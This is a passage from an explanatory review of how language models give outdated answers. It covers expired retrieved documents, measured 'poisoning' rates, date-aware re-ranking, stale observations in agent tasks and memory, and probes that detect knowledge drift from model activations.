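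Looking up the source may even make a reader trust the mistaken advice more. The 2014 review that Mistral cited on probiotics exists and reached the conclusion Mistral gave, so only someone who searched for a later version would find the problem. Huang and colleagues describe a similar risk with sacituzumab govitecan, a drug for advanced urinary tract cancer. In 2024 a European guideline suggested considering it and reported that tumours had responded in 27 per cent of patients. The 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug lost its American approval for this cancer. An outdated model could recommend the drug, cite a real guideline and a real response rate, and expose a patient to severe side effects without a confirmed gain in survival.

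That patient is hypothetical, as are the other injuries Huang and colleagues describe. The studies of models discussed here document wrong answers, but none followed patients to see whether anyone acted on the advice and came to harm. Showing that a model's answer harmed someone would require a record of the answer, evidence that it influenced the treatment, and a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The likely harms to a man who takes an unnecessary beta-blocker are tiredness, dizziness or a slow pulse, which he and his doctor could easily attribute to age or to the heart attack itself.

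## When retrieval supplies evidence that has expired

In most of the cases so far, a model's stored knowledge was out of date and a current document would have corrected it. But sometimes a model that would have given the current answer from stored knowledge searches, finds an old document and repeats its outdated information. The document is genuine and was right when it was written, so checking the citation will not reveal the error.

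### How retrieval works and where time enters

Once a system has written a query, the search engine compares it with an index, a stored collection of pages or passages. Some engines score each passage by the words it shares with the query. Others use an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A second program, the re-ranker, may then reorder the best matches. The system adds the top few passages to the model's input, and the model then writes its answer.

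Each stage of retrieval can fail to filter out an expired document. An index often holds old and new versions of the same page. An old guideline and its replacement cover the same subject in much the same words, so both match the query. A re-ranker that favours recent documents depends on accurate dates. The model may follow an old passage even when the current one is retrieved with it.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the later stages, using a search engine over current and past versions of Wikipedia articles and questions about facts that had changed between versions. When the ranking ignored dates, the top five results included a current document for 87 per cent of questions and an outdated one for 88 per cent. Penalising older documents in the ranking reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50 per cent, but it also reduced the share with a current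 one to 70 per cent. The task was probably harder than an ordinary web search, because the outdated documents were near-copies of the current ones.

The researchers then gave models four passages at a time and scored each model as its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With one current passage and three irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B scored 88. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, its score fell to 66, and its share of wrong answers rose from 5 to 15 per cent. The order of the passages also affected scores, but in opposite directions for different models. Llama scored 79 with the newest passage first and 54 with the oldest first, while the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 5 with the newest first and 48 with the oldest first. Models tended to give confident wrong answers when the search found only outdated passages, but more often replied that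 they did not know when it found nothing useful.

### A doctrine that ended on 28 June 2024

For forty years, American federal courts followed the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. If a statute was silent or ambiguous on the question in dispute, a court had to accept the responsible agency's interpretation if it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the law differently. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges may still consider an agency's view, but they must now decide for themselves what the statute means.

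Suppose a company wants to challenge a regulation and asks a legal assistant whether a court would have to accept the agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The model behind the assistant has a recent cutoff and would correctly answer no from its training. But the assistant first searches a law firm's archive and finds a clear memo from 2022 saying that the court must defer. If the model follows the memo, the company may drop a case it could have won.

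A document can also expire in part. The U.S. Supreme Court left in place the earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under Chevron. A 2010 judgment may therefore be out of date on how courts should read statutes but still be good authority on the regulation it upheld. A system that discarded every document relying on Chevron would lose valid law.

### How often an old document overturns a right answer

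The most detailed study of this problem is *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026). They collected 317 reversals from official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each reversal has a question, the current and former answers, and a short document supporting each answer.

When six open models received current documents for the medical questions, they corrected 97 to 100 per cent of the answers they had got wrong without help, and changed none of their right answers to wrong ones. The test covered only medicine, and the prompt told the models to follow the document. Still, the result shows that retrieval can correct outdated knowledge almost completely when the evidence is current and states the answer plainly.

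To measure the damage from old documents, Ahmed and colleagues counted only the questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval. This separates errors that the document caused from errors the model would have made anyway. If E is the set of those questions for a given model, the poisoning rate is

P = (1/|E|) × Σ 1[ŷ(i) ≠ y*(i)], summed over every question i in E

where ŷ(i) is the model's answer after it receives the old document, y*(i) is the current answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. In words, P is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly on its own. In the main test, the old document turned 39 of those answers wrong, so P is 39/51, or 76 per cent.

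In the mildest version of the test, the prompt gave the old recommendation and its year, without any instruction to trust it. On the medical questions, this flipped 30 per cent of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37 per cent of those from Qwen2.5 7B. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned, the rates rose to 66 and 75 per cent. A developer might add this instruction to stop a model from relying on outdated knowledge.

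The main test combined that instruction with a header labelling the document "most current", which was false for the old documents. Without the instruction, the header raised Qwen's rate from 37 to 61 per cent but barely affected Llama's. With the instruction, it made no detectable difference to either. The table gives the main results for four open models, followed by a separate test of GPT-5.5.

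| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39 of 51 (76%) | 34 of 55 (62%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 20 of 37 (54%) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47 of 55 (85%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 of 56 (66%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 of 64 (91%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |
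| GPT-5.5 | 74 of 83 (89%) | 12 of 46 (26%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |

Better stored knowledge did not protect the models from expired evidence. Without retrieval, GPT-5.5 answered between 92 and 100 per cent of the questions in each subject correctly, but when given expired evidence it no longer answered correctly on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had got right. The GPT-5.5 samples in the other subjects are small. The larger open models were more vulnerable than the smaller ones in medicine and less vulnerable in software.

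A rough calculation shows when retrieval is worth having. Suppose each search returns one document, which is outdated in a share s of cases, and an outdated document never corrects a wrong answer. If a is the model's accuracy without retrieval and c its accuracy with a current document, then

accuracy with retrieval = (1 − s) × c + s × a × (1 − P)

For Qwen2.5 7B in medicine, a is 59 per cent, c is 99 per cent and P is 76 per cent, so retrieval improves accuracy as long as fewer than about 47 per cent of searches return an outdated document. For a model that is right 95 per cent of the time on its own, always right with a current document, and as easily misled as GPT-5.5 was in medicine, the limit is about 6 per cent. A model with better stored knowledge gains less from retrieval and has more correct answers to lose, so it needs an index with fewer outdated documents.

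These rates measure what happens once an outdated document is in the prompt, not how often a search would retrieve one. Ahmed and colleagues put one document in each prompt, a single sentence stating a recommendation and a year. A real guideline page would include its reasoning and perhaps a notice that a newer edition exists, and a real search would usually return other pages that might contradict it.

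Comparisons between models are also uncertain, because each model's rate covers only the questions it got right. Llama 3.1 70B has 75 law questions in its set and the 8B version has 60, and the extra ones may be harder. Comparing old and recent medical reversals raises the same problem, because the two sets contain different questions. Claude Opus 4.5 answered all of the long-settled questions correctly but only 87 per cent of the recent ones, and Qwen2.5 7B fell from 97 to 61 per cent. Recency probably explains much of the drop, but the recent questions may also be harder.

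GPT-4o graded the answers. Its grades matched the final human labels on 92.5 per cent of a sample of 200 answers, but on only 84 per cent of those about platform policy.

### Stored knowledge against a document

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether models follow documents that conflict with their stored knowledge. In one experiment, models kept their own answer 47 per cent of the time, while in another they followed the document 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to how the researchers made their false documents. The first group swapped one name for another in an existing passage but left the rest of the passage fitting the original name, while the second used fluent, consistent text.

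His own experiment used 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, each paired with one sentence giving a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98 per cent. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, the rates fell to 85 and 84 per cent. Models also followed the false sentence less often when the subject was popular. With its own answer already in the conversation, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 85 per cent of obscure subjects and 54 per cent of popular ones.

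These rates are far higher than the 30 and 37 per cent that Ahmed and colleagues found without an instruction. The difference may come from the questions, or from the fact that the medical documents had an old year attached and Jeripity Venkata's sentences did not.

Getting a model to answer before it reads the document therefore offers some protection against expired evidence, but it would also make the model resist current evidence. In this experiment, the result depended on how popular the subject was, and popularity doesn't indicate whether the stored answer is still true. No fixed level of trust in documents works in every case, because a model trained on a decade of articles about President Maduro should defer to this morning's news, while one trained on many articles about the end of Chevron should trust what it learned over a memo from 2022.

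Models may be least responsive to retrieved documents on the topics where their own knowledge is most likely to be outdated. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a keynote lecture, reports that documents are least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured change by the number of edits to a fact's database entry. But most of his questions were about stable facts, for which frequent edits reflect editors' activity more than changes in the facts themselves.

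A model can also doubt a document and follow it anyway. Ahmed and colleagues showed two small models the medical recommendations one at a time, with the date of the source and the date of the question, and asked whether each was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5 7B called 76 of the 87 outdated recommendations uncertain and one superseded, and called 86 of the 87 current ones current. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, Qwen still got 36 of 49 questions wrong after flagging the document as uncertain.

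Qwen's flags would have been useful for screening out outdated documents. It flagged 77 of 87 with only one false alarm, although it may simply have treated older years as a sign that a document was outdated. Llama 3.1 8B's flags would have been much less useful, because it labelled every outdated recommendation superseded but also 39 of the current ones. A developer could ask a model about each document's status before letting it answer, and withhold the documents it flags. The usual procedure, in which the model reads and answers in one step, doesn't include this check.

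### The same document on two dates

An outdated document and a current one differ in content as well as in age, so a model might follow one and reject the other for reasons unrelated to time. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals whose official sources clearly showed when the old rule stopped applying. For each reversal, they gave every model the same old document, question and two possible answers, and changed only the supposed date of the question. In the Chevron example, the 2022 memo supports the right answer if the question is dated May 2024 and the wrong one if it is dated May 2025.

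The measure is the applicability gap,

G = R(valid) − R(expired)

where R is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer, first while the document is valid and then after it has expired. A model that uses the document exactly as long as it applies has a gap of 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always follows the document has a gap of 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that always ignores it (0 − 0).

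One version gave the models only the dates of the document and the question. Two others also included when the old rule stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

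The two large models switched from the old answer to the current one on only six or seven of the 50 questions when given dates alone, but on all 50 when the expiry was in a table. The small models improved much less.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models have a strong ability to judge whether evidence applies, which ordinary dates fail to bring out, but their experiment also allows a more modest interpretation. To tell from the dates 2022 and 2025 that the Chevron memo has expired, a reader must also know that the law changed in 2024. Models are poor at recalling when such changes happened, as GPT-5 was when Guan and colleagues asked it to date changes in medical guidelines. The explicit statement supplies the missing date, so the model only has to compare it with the date of the question. The experiment therefore shows that large models will apply an expiry date when given one,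 which is what matters in practice, but it is weaker evidence that they could work out the expiry themselves.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of the two large models. They took the activity at the position of the question's date in a prompt where the document was valid, and copied it into the prompt where the document had expired. This moved the model's preference back towards the old answer by almost exactly as much as changing the date did. Copying the activity at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers, so the models seem to handle expiry as they do other comparisons. The test used only 20 questions per model, chosen because the model had already responded to the date as it should.

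### Ranking by date

A system can also try to keep old documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that takes the four best matches and scores each one as

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Similarity measures how closely the document matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and supersession is 1 if the text explicitly mentions replacing earlier advice and 0 otherwise. The index held one current and two outdated documents for each question.

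With accurate dates, the re-ranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. But more than half of the initially correct answers still became wrong. The formula suggests this is partly because a small difference in date adds little to a document's score. If an index covers 40 years, a document two years newer than another gains only 0.5 × 2/40, or 0.025 points. The older document still ranks higher if its similarity is more than 0.05 higher, unless the newer one includes a statement that it replaces earlier advice.

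Without dates, the re-ranker made little difference, and poisoning rose slightly in one of the four comparisons. With wrong dates, it never chose the current document. Wrong dates are common on the web, partly because website owners can make a page look new by correcting a typo, which resets its "last updated" date.

Language models used as re-rankers also respond to such dates. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages for each query, then added invented publication dates that made the highest-ranked passages look oldest and had the models rank them again. Every model moved newer-looking passages up, even though the dates had nothing to do with the content. On average, the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of queries. A complete reversal would have made them 90 years newer,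 so relevance still counted for much more than date, but individual passages moved by as many as 95 places.

The newest document is not always the right one either, since a question about the law in 2022 needs the 2022 memo. Ahmed and colleagues therefore recommend recording when a document takes effect, when it stops applying and what replaces it. This takes continuing work, because nobody writing the Chevron memo in 2022 could have known when it would expire. Someone had to return to it after the ruling and mark which parts no longer held. Without this upkeep, an archive will have accurate publication dates but will not show which documents have expired.

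### Observations that expire during a task

When an agent checks a price, a calendar or a bank balance, the result stays in its input like a retrieved document and can go out of date before the agent finishes the task. The model's cutoff is irrelevant here, since the result may be only minutes old.

The constant-rate formula from the discussion of cutoffs applies on this scale too. If the availability of a hotel room changes on average every 30 minutes, an observation made ten minutes ago has a 28 per cent chance of being out of date. A film's running time recorded a year ago has almost no chance of being out of date. A good agent would therefore check the room's availability again but not the film's running time.

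*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents make this distinction. The researchers wrote 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user then asked a question that depended on the result. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long wait before the question. People judged whether the agent should look again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement.

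The researchers scored 18 models by averaging two rates: how often a model looked again when people wanted it to, and how often it didn't when people thought it unnecessary. A model that always or never looked again would score 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55 per cent. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 per cent. The timestamps led most models to use their tools more often, even when nothing was likely to have changed.

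The models also looked again more often in longer conversations, whether or not they had timestamps, which suggests they partly used message count as a proxy for elapsed time. The Qwen3 models cited a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4 per cent of examples. Adding a reminder that the environment might change had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as o3 but few others. Training small open models on the human judgements produced large gains. *ChronoState* (2026) explores another remedy, passing the elapsed time to the model through a separate internal channel instead of the prompt.

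Cheng and colleagues studied waits between a user's messages. Shorter gaps occur within the agent's own work, between checking a condition and acting on the result. An agent might confirm that a meeting slot is free, then send the invitations after a colleague has taken it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 ordinary banking, travel and office-software tasks that each required at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later step relied on an earlier check that could have gone out of date.

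The researchers combined several safeguards, including rewritten instructions and a monitor for risky sequences of calls, and lowered the share of runs with the problem from 12 to 8 per cent. Merging the check and the action into a single operation shortened the average gap between them from 1.8 seconds to less than a tenth of a second. On its own, the monitor caught only 14 per cent of the risky sequences in the agent's own plans.

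A gap of two seconds is harmless in most everyday tasks. The hotel room has about a 0.1 per cent chance of changing in that time. If the agent waits an hour for a person to approve the booking, the chance rises to 86 per cent. Adding human review as a safeguard can therefore make the agent's information less reliable unless the agent checks again afterwards. The estimate assumes that changes happen by chance, but Lilienthal and Hong are mainly concerned with people who change something deliberately. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that later researchers found the same weakness in ten open-source agents that operate web browsers.

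Standard tests can easily miss these failures. *STT-Arena* (2026) points out that many agent benchmarks use a simulated world that changes only when the agent acts. An agent that never rechecks anything is not penalized there. *STT-Arena* instead lets the time or the agent's location trigger sudden changes mid-task.

Assistants that remember users across many conversations have the same difficulty over months. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and later mentions having broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it implies that the assistant should no longer plan a week of bicycle commutes. The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios and hid the two messages in long conversation histories. For each scenario, they asked directly whether the old fact still held, asked a question that wrongly assumed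 it did, and made an ordinary request that depended on the change. The best of the systems they tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2 per cent correctly. Systems often retrieved the newer message and still acted on the old one.

Searching by similarity makes this worse, since a request about commuting resembles the old message about cycling more than the new one about a broken leg. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories depend on which, so that new evidence about the leg can also invalidate the plan to cycle. The old memory stays on file as history, because the user may later ask how they used to get to work. The links help only if the system recognises that a new message affects an old memory, which Chao and colleagues found current systems have trouble doing.

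## Can a model's internal states show that its knowledge is old?

Searches take time and money and can return expired documents, so a system may verify only some of its answers and need a way to choose which. Confidence is a poor guide, because a model can be as confident in an outdated belief as in a current one. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity instead. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from this activity whether a fact has changed since the model's cutoff.

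### Dated facts and five kinds of answer

The researchers took their facts from Wikidata, a public database that records when people took up and left many posts. The facts cover who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. The dataset has 1,342 facts and 3,511 queries, each about one fact in one year between 2010 and 2026, such as who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. They kept only years in which the post had one holder throughout, so every query has a single right answer.

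A fact has drifted if the recorded answer at the model's cutoff differs from the one on 27 April 2026, the date of the researchers' copy of Wikidata. If a(t) is the recorded answer at time t,

drifted = 1 if a(cutoff) ≠ a(27 April 2026), and 0 otherwise

A fact is labeled as drifted if it changed after the model's cutoff date, regardless of what the model answers. The same fact can therefore have drifted for one model but not for a newer one.

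The researchers then sorted the answers by this label and the name the model gave. In their example, the model is asked who coaches a team in 2026. A coached the team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C from 2023 onward.

| Model's cutoff | Coach named | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | C | Stable-correct |
| 2024 | A or B | Anachronism |
| 2022 | A | Stale recall |
| 2022 | B | Obsolete-current |
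| 2022 | D, who never had the job | Confabulation |

B is outdated, but it is the best answer a model with a 2022 cutoff could give from its training data. ChatGPT made the same kind of error when it claimed that Maduro was still in power, which was true at its cutoff but no longer was. Naming A is a worse error because A had left two years before the cutoff.

Most of the wrong answers about drifted facts were confabulations rather than outdated answers. For Llama 2, the oldest model tested, 864 were confabulations, 190 were stale recall and 165 were obsolete-current. Some of the confabulations may name real former holders who are missing from Wikidata. Still, the probe's task is to detect whether a fact has changed, not whether the model has given an old answer.

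### How the probe learns

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. The researchers recorded the activation h at the first meaningful piece of the model's answer. The probe multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

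P(drifted) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. The language model stays unchanged. Each language model has its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff.

A probe trained on a question about a team's coach in 2024 could get the 2025 question right just by recognising the team. To prevent this, the researchers kept all the queries about each fact together, in either the training set or the test set. They used 80 per cent of the facts for training and 20 per cent for testing.

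The year in the question is another shortcut. According to the paper's appendix, a query counted as drifted in practice if the person holding the post in the queried year had taken it after the model's cutoff, so no question about 2015 can be drifted for a model with a 2022 cutoff. The researchers therefore used only years after each model's cutoff year, which lowered the scores by 0.09 on average.

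This restriction weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it, because questions about later years are still more likely to involve drift. If people hold a post for four years on average, the chance that someone new holds it is 22 per cent one year after the cutoff and 53 per cent after three years.

### How well the probe works

The measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen drifted query gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that has not drifted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

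| Model | Assumed cutoff | AUROC of drift probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.83 |

The three models with the latest cutoffs have the lowest scores. An earlier cutoff leaves more years to ask about, which gives the probe more examples and makes the year in the question more informative.

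Methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. One measured entropy, or how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Another asked the model the same question repeatedly and measured how much the meaning of its answers varied. The comparison is not entirely fair, because nobody had trained these methods to detect drift, but it does show that confidence is a poor sign of staleness. A model repeats an outdated name as consistently as a current one. On average, 31 per cent of the stale-recall answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer, and an entropy threshold at the 80th percentile missed 55 per cent of them.

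Elbadry and colleagues also argue that models represent drift separately from correctness and uncertainty. A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the drift probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to those of the correctness and uncertainty probes. The cosine of the angle between directions was typically about 0.025 and at most 0.09, where 0 means perpendicular. This is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

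The researchers got better evidence by removing the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and training a new drift probe. AUROC changed by at most 0.002, and by at most 0.006 when they removed ten directions for either property. These tests cover only information that a linear probe can extract.

### Choosing which answers to verify

The practical use is to decide which answers to look up. In a simulation, the researchers ranked each model's test queries by various scores and checked the top 20 per cent against Wikidata.

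| Ranking method | Share of stale facts caught |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| First-token entropy | 45% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The figure for first-token entropy is hard to reconcile with entropy's near-chance AUROC in the main test. The comparison with past rates of change is more convincing, because that method also scored clearly above chance on AUROC. A separate test counted only errors where the model named a real past or present holder. At the same budget, the drift probe caught 66 per cent of these errors and the best of nine other methods caught 34 per cent.

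Even with the drift probe, 37 per cent of stale facts went unchecked. The simulation also assumed that every check returned the right answer, but real searches often don't. The probe's advantage nearly disappeared for posts with no recorded change before the cutoff, where it caught 48 per cent of stale facts, compared with 44 per cent for entropy. This group includes the long-settled facts whose sudden reversal would surprise people most.

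### What the probe could be reading

A model whose training data ended in September 2022 cannot have learned that a team changed its coach in 2024. The probe must be using something in the older data that correlates with later changes, unless the data ran past the assumed cutoff.

How often a post changes hands explains part of the probe's performance. The researchers built a baseline by applying the constant-rate formula to each post's record before the cutoff and the time between the cutoff and the queried year. On the 92 per cent of queries about posts with at least one earlier change, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.71 and the probe 0.91. On the other 8 per cent, the baseline did no better than chance, while the probe reached 0.78. A post's recorded rate of change and the year in the question therefore cannot explain the whole result. The model may also have learned how long people usually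 stay in similar jobs, which would help with posts that have no recorded changes.

This baseline ignores how long the current holder has served. Suppose two countries have each changed prime minister every four years on average. One prime minister won an election a month before the cutoff, and the other must step down three months after it. The baseline treats them alike, but a model trained on newspapers could distinguish them. Its training data may also include reports that a coach's contract was about to expire, that a chairman had named a successor, or that a company had agreed to a takeover. None of the controls accounts for length of service or announced successions.

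Indirect evidence fits this explanation. The researchers counted how often the holders' names appeared near a year or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest. The signal also carried over to 14 new kinds of fact, on which a probe trained only on the original four kinds had an average AUROC of 0.79.

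Training data from after the assumed cutoff is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff. To allow for this, Elbadry and colleagues dropped facts from the probe's training set whose labels would change if the cutoff were off by up to 12 months. The AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.84, but the test facts stayed the same, so a model might still have read about some of the changes in the test. Late data is unlikely to explain the result for Mistral 7B, whose probe scored highest of the six. As Pęzik and colleagues point out, an open model cannot contain knowledge from after its release, and Mistral released this one in September 2023, the same month as its assumed cutoff.

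The controls rule out the simplest explanation, that the probe reacts to old names. Stale-recall and anachronism answers both name former holders, but the fact changed after the cutoff only in the stale-recall cases. The probe gave stale-recall answers a higher average score in every model. For Llama 2, the averages were +4.1 for stale recall and −5.7 for anachronisms, where positive scores predict drift.

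The researchers' main evidence that the signal is specific to each model comes from comparing pairs of models with different cutoffs. They picked facts that had changed between the two cutoffs, asked both models the same questions, and scored each model with its own probe. The model with the earlier cutoff scored higher in 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of comparisons, so the score cannot depend on the question alone.

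But each probe had learned from labels based on its own model's cutoff, so the difference in cutoffs could have affected the scores through the labels. Probes that had learned only how far a year lies beyond their model's cutoff would also tend to score the older model higher. The comparison may also have included facts from the probes' training, since one pair had 985 matched queries and a fifth of the dataset is only about 700.

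A sharper test would use only changes that nobody could have expected, such as deaths in accidents, and match each former holder with a similar holder who stayed in the post. If the probe did no better than chance on these pairs, it would be forecasting from old evidence. If it still did well, late training data would be the likely reason.

A model's internal states may also reflect the order in which it learned things. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six batches of facts about famous people, one batch after another, with made-up names in place of the real ones. A probe could tell names in the first batch from names in the last with about 90 per cent accuracy, even for names that were not in the probe's training data. Differences in the model's confidence did not explain the result.

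A drift probe might use a similar trace if a developer adds newer documents late in training. The trace should be much weaker if old and new documents are mixed from the start. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found no trace when they shuffled all six batches together from the beginning.

### Knowing that a fact may have changed

Under all of these explanations, the model still lacks the new answer. In the example, a high score is a reason for an operator to look up the team's current coach. The training data may include C as an assistant coach or a former player, but it does not include C's appointment as coach. Even an honest report of everything in the activations, which is the aim of the latent-knowledge proposal, could not supply that fact.

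Attempts to change the answers directly had the same limit. Elbadry and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for outdated and correct answers about heads of government, and added it to the activations while the models answered. This lowered the outdated name's logit, the number a model converts into a word's probability, in all five models tested. In Llama 2, that logit fell by 3.50, but the current holder's rose by only 0.03. In Gemma 2 9B, the current holder's logit rose by 4.04, but in three of the five models the intervention also weakened correct answers about unchanged facts and favoured past holders. The intervention weakens the model's leading answer, whether or not that answer is out of date.

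Removing the direction changed none of Llama 2's 300 test answers and fewer than a tenth of those from the other models tested. The researchers conclude that models store a signal of this kind without using it to answer. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the removed direction shares less than 2 per cent of its variance with the drift probe's direction. It is still unknown whether models use the signal the probe reads.

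### Whether newer models know where their knowledge ends

All six probed models have 9 billion parameters or fewer and assumed cutoffs between 2022 and 2024. Outsiders cannot probe the leading commercial models this way, because the companies don't release the models' activations. But they can compare what a newer model knows with what it claims to know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,226 dated facts about American inflation, share prices, interest rates and similar subjects. The researchers first asked each model to choose the correct value from a short list. In a separate question, the model chose a value together with a statement that it knew the answer or was guessing. The researchers left out numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure, so guessing would succeed about 27 per cent of the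 time.

GPT-5 answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly but claimed to know only 38 per cent of the answers. When it claimed not to know an answer, it was still right 61 per cent of the time. But its accuracy and its claims of knowledge both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff, and it claimed to know none of the 231 later facts in the test. By contrast, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell to chance after mid-2021, but it went on claiming knowledge until early 2023.

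Instructions changed how often GPT-5 claimed to know an outcome, but not the knowledge behind its answers. When Qian and colleagues asked it to predict a figure, it claimed to know the outcome already 39 per cent of the time. When they also told it to answer as if on a date before the figure came out, that share fell to 1 per cent, but its accuracy stayed at about 75 per cent.

These facts never go out of date because each one is about a specific time, such as the inflation rate for June 2023. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can identify where its knowledge ends, not whether it can recognize that an old belief may have become false. A model could correctly say that it has no inflation figures for 2025 yet be sure that Olaf Scholz is still Germany's chancellor.

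### Forecasting past the cutoff

A model given its cutoff and the current date can calculate how much time has passed between them. If nobody supplies the date, it can estimate the gap from the usual release schedule. For Claude Fable 5.1, the average gap over its first year of release would be about eight months if people used it evenly throughout that year. Some models lack even their cutoff date. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave inconsistent cutoff dates and usually treated 2024 as the future, although the company released them in April 2025.

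A model that knows the gap between its training cutoff and the present can try to forecast what happened in it. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested this with 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving models only the question and no search tool. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70 per cent for an event that happens scores 0.09.

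On the later questions, four Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 4.1 and 4.6) had error scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216, so the models' knowledge reduced the error by only 11 to 15 per cent. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones. The small Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.234, worse than the constant forecast.

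Even this modest gain may come partly from memory. Li and colleagues treated questions resolved from 30 June 2025 onward as beyond the Claude models' training data, but they list later cutoffs for three of the four models, including one in January 2026. Memory may have helped little overall, since the same models scored slightly worse on questions resolved by the end of 2024 than on these later ones. *WorldReasoner* (2026), which also tested models with the question alone, found that performance dropped after the cutoff. On Li and colleagues' later questions, the Claude models did worse on heavily traded questions than on obscure ones, but the earlier questions showed no such gap. People are also most likely to ask a chatbot about prominent recent events.

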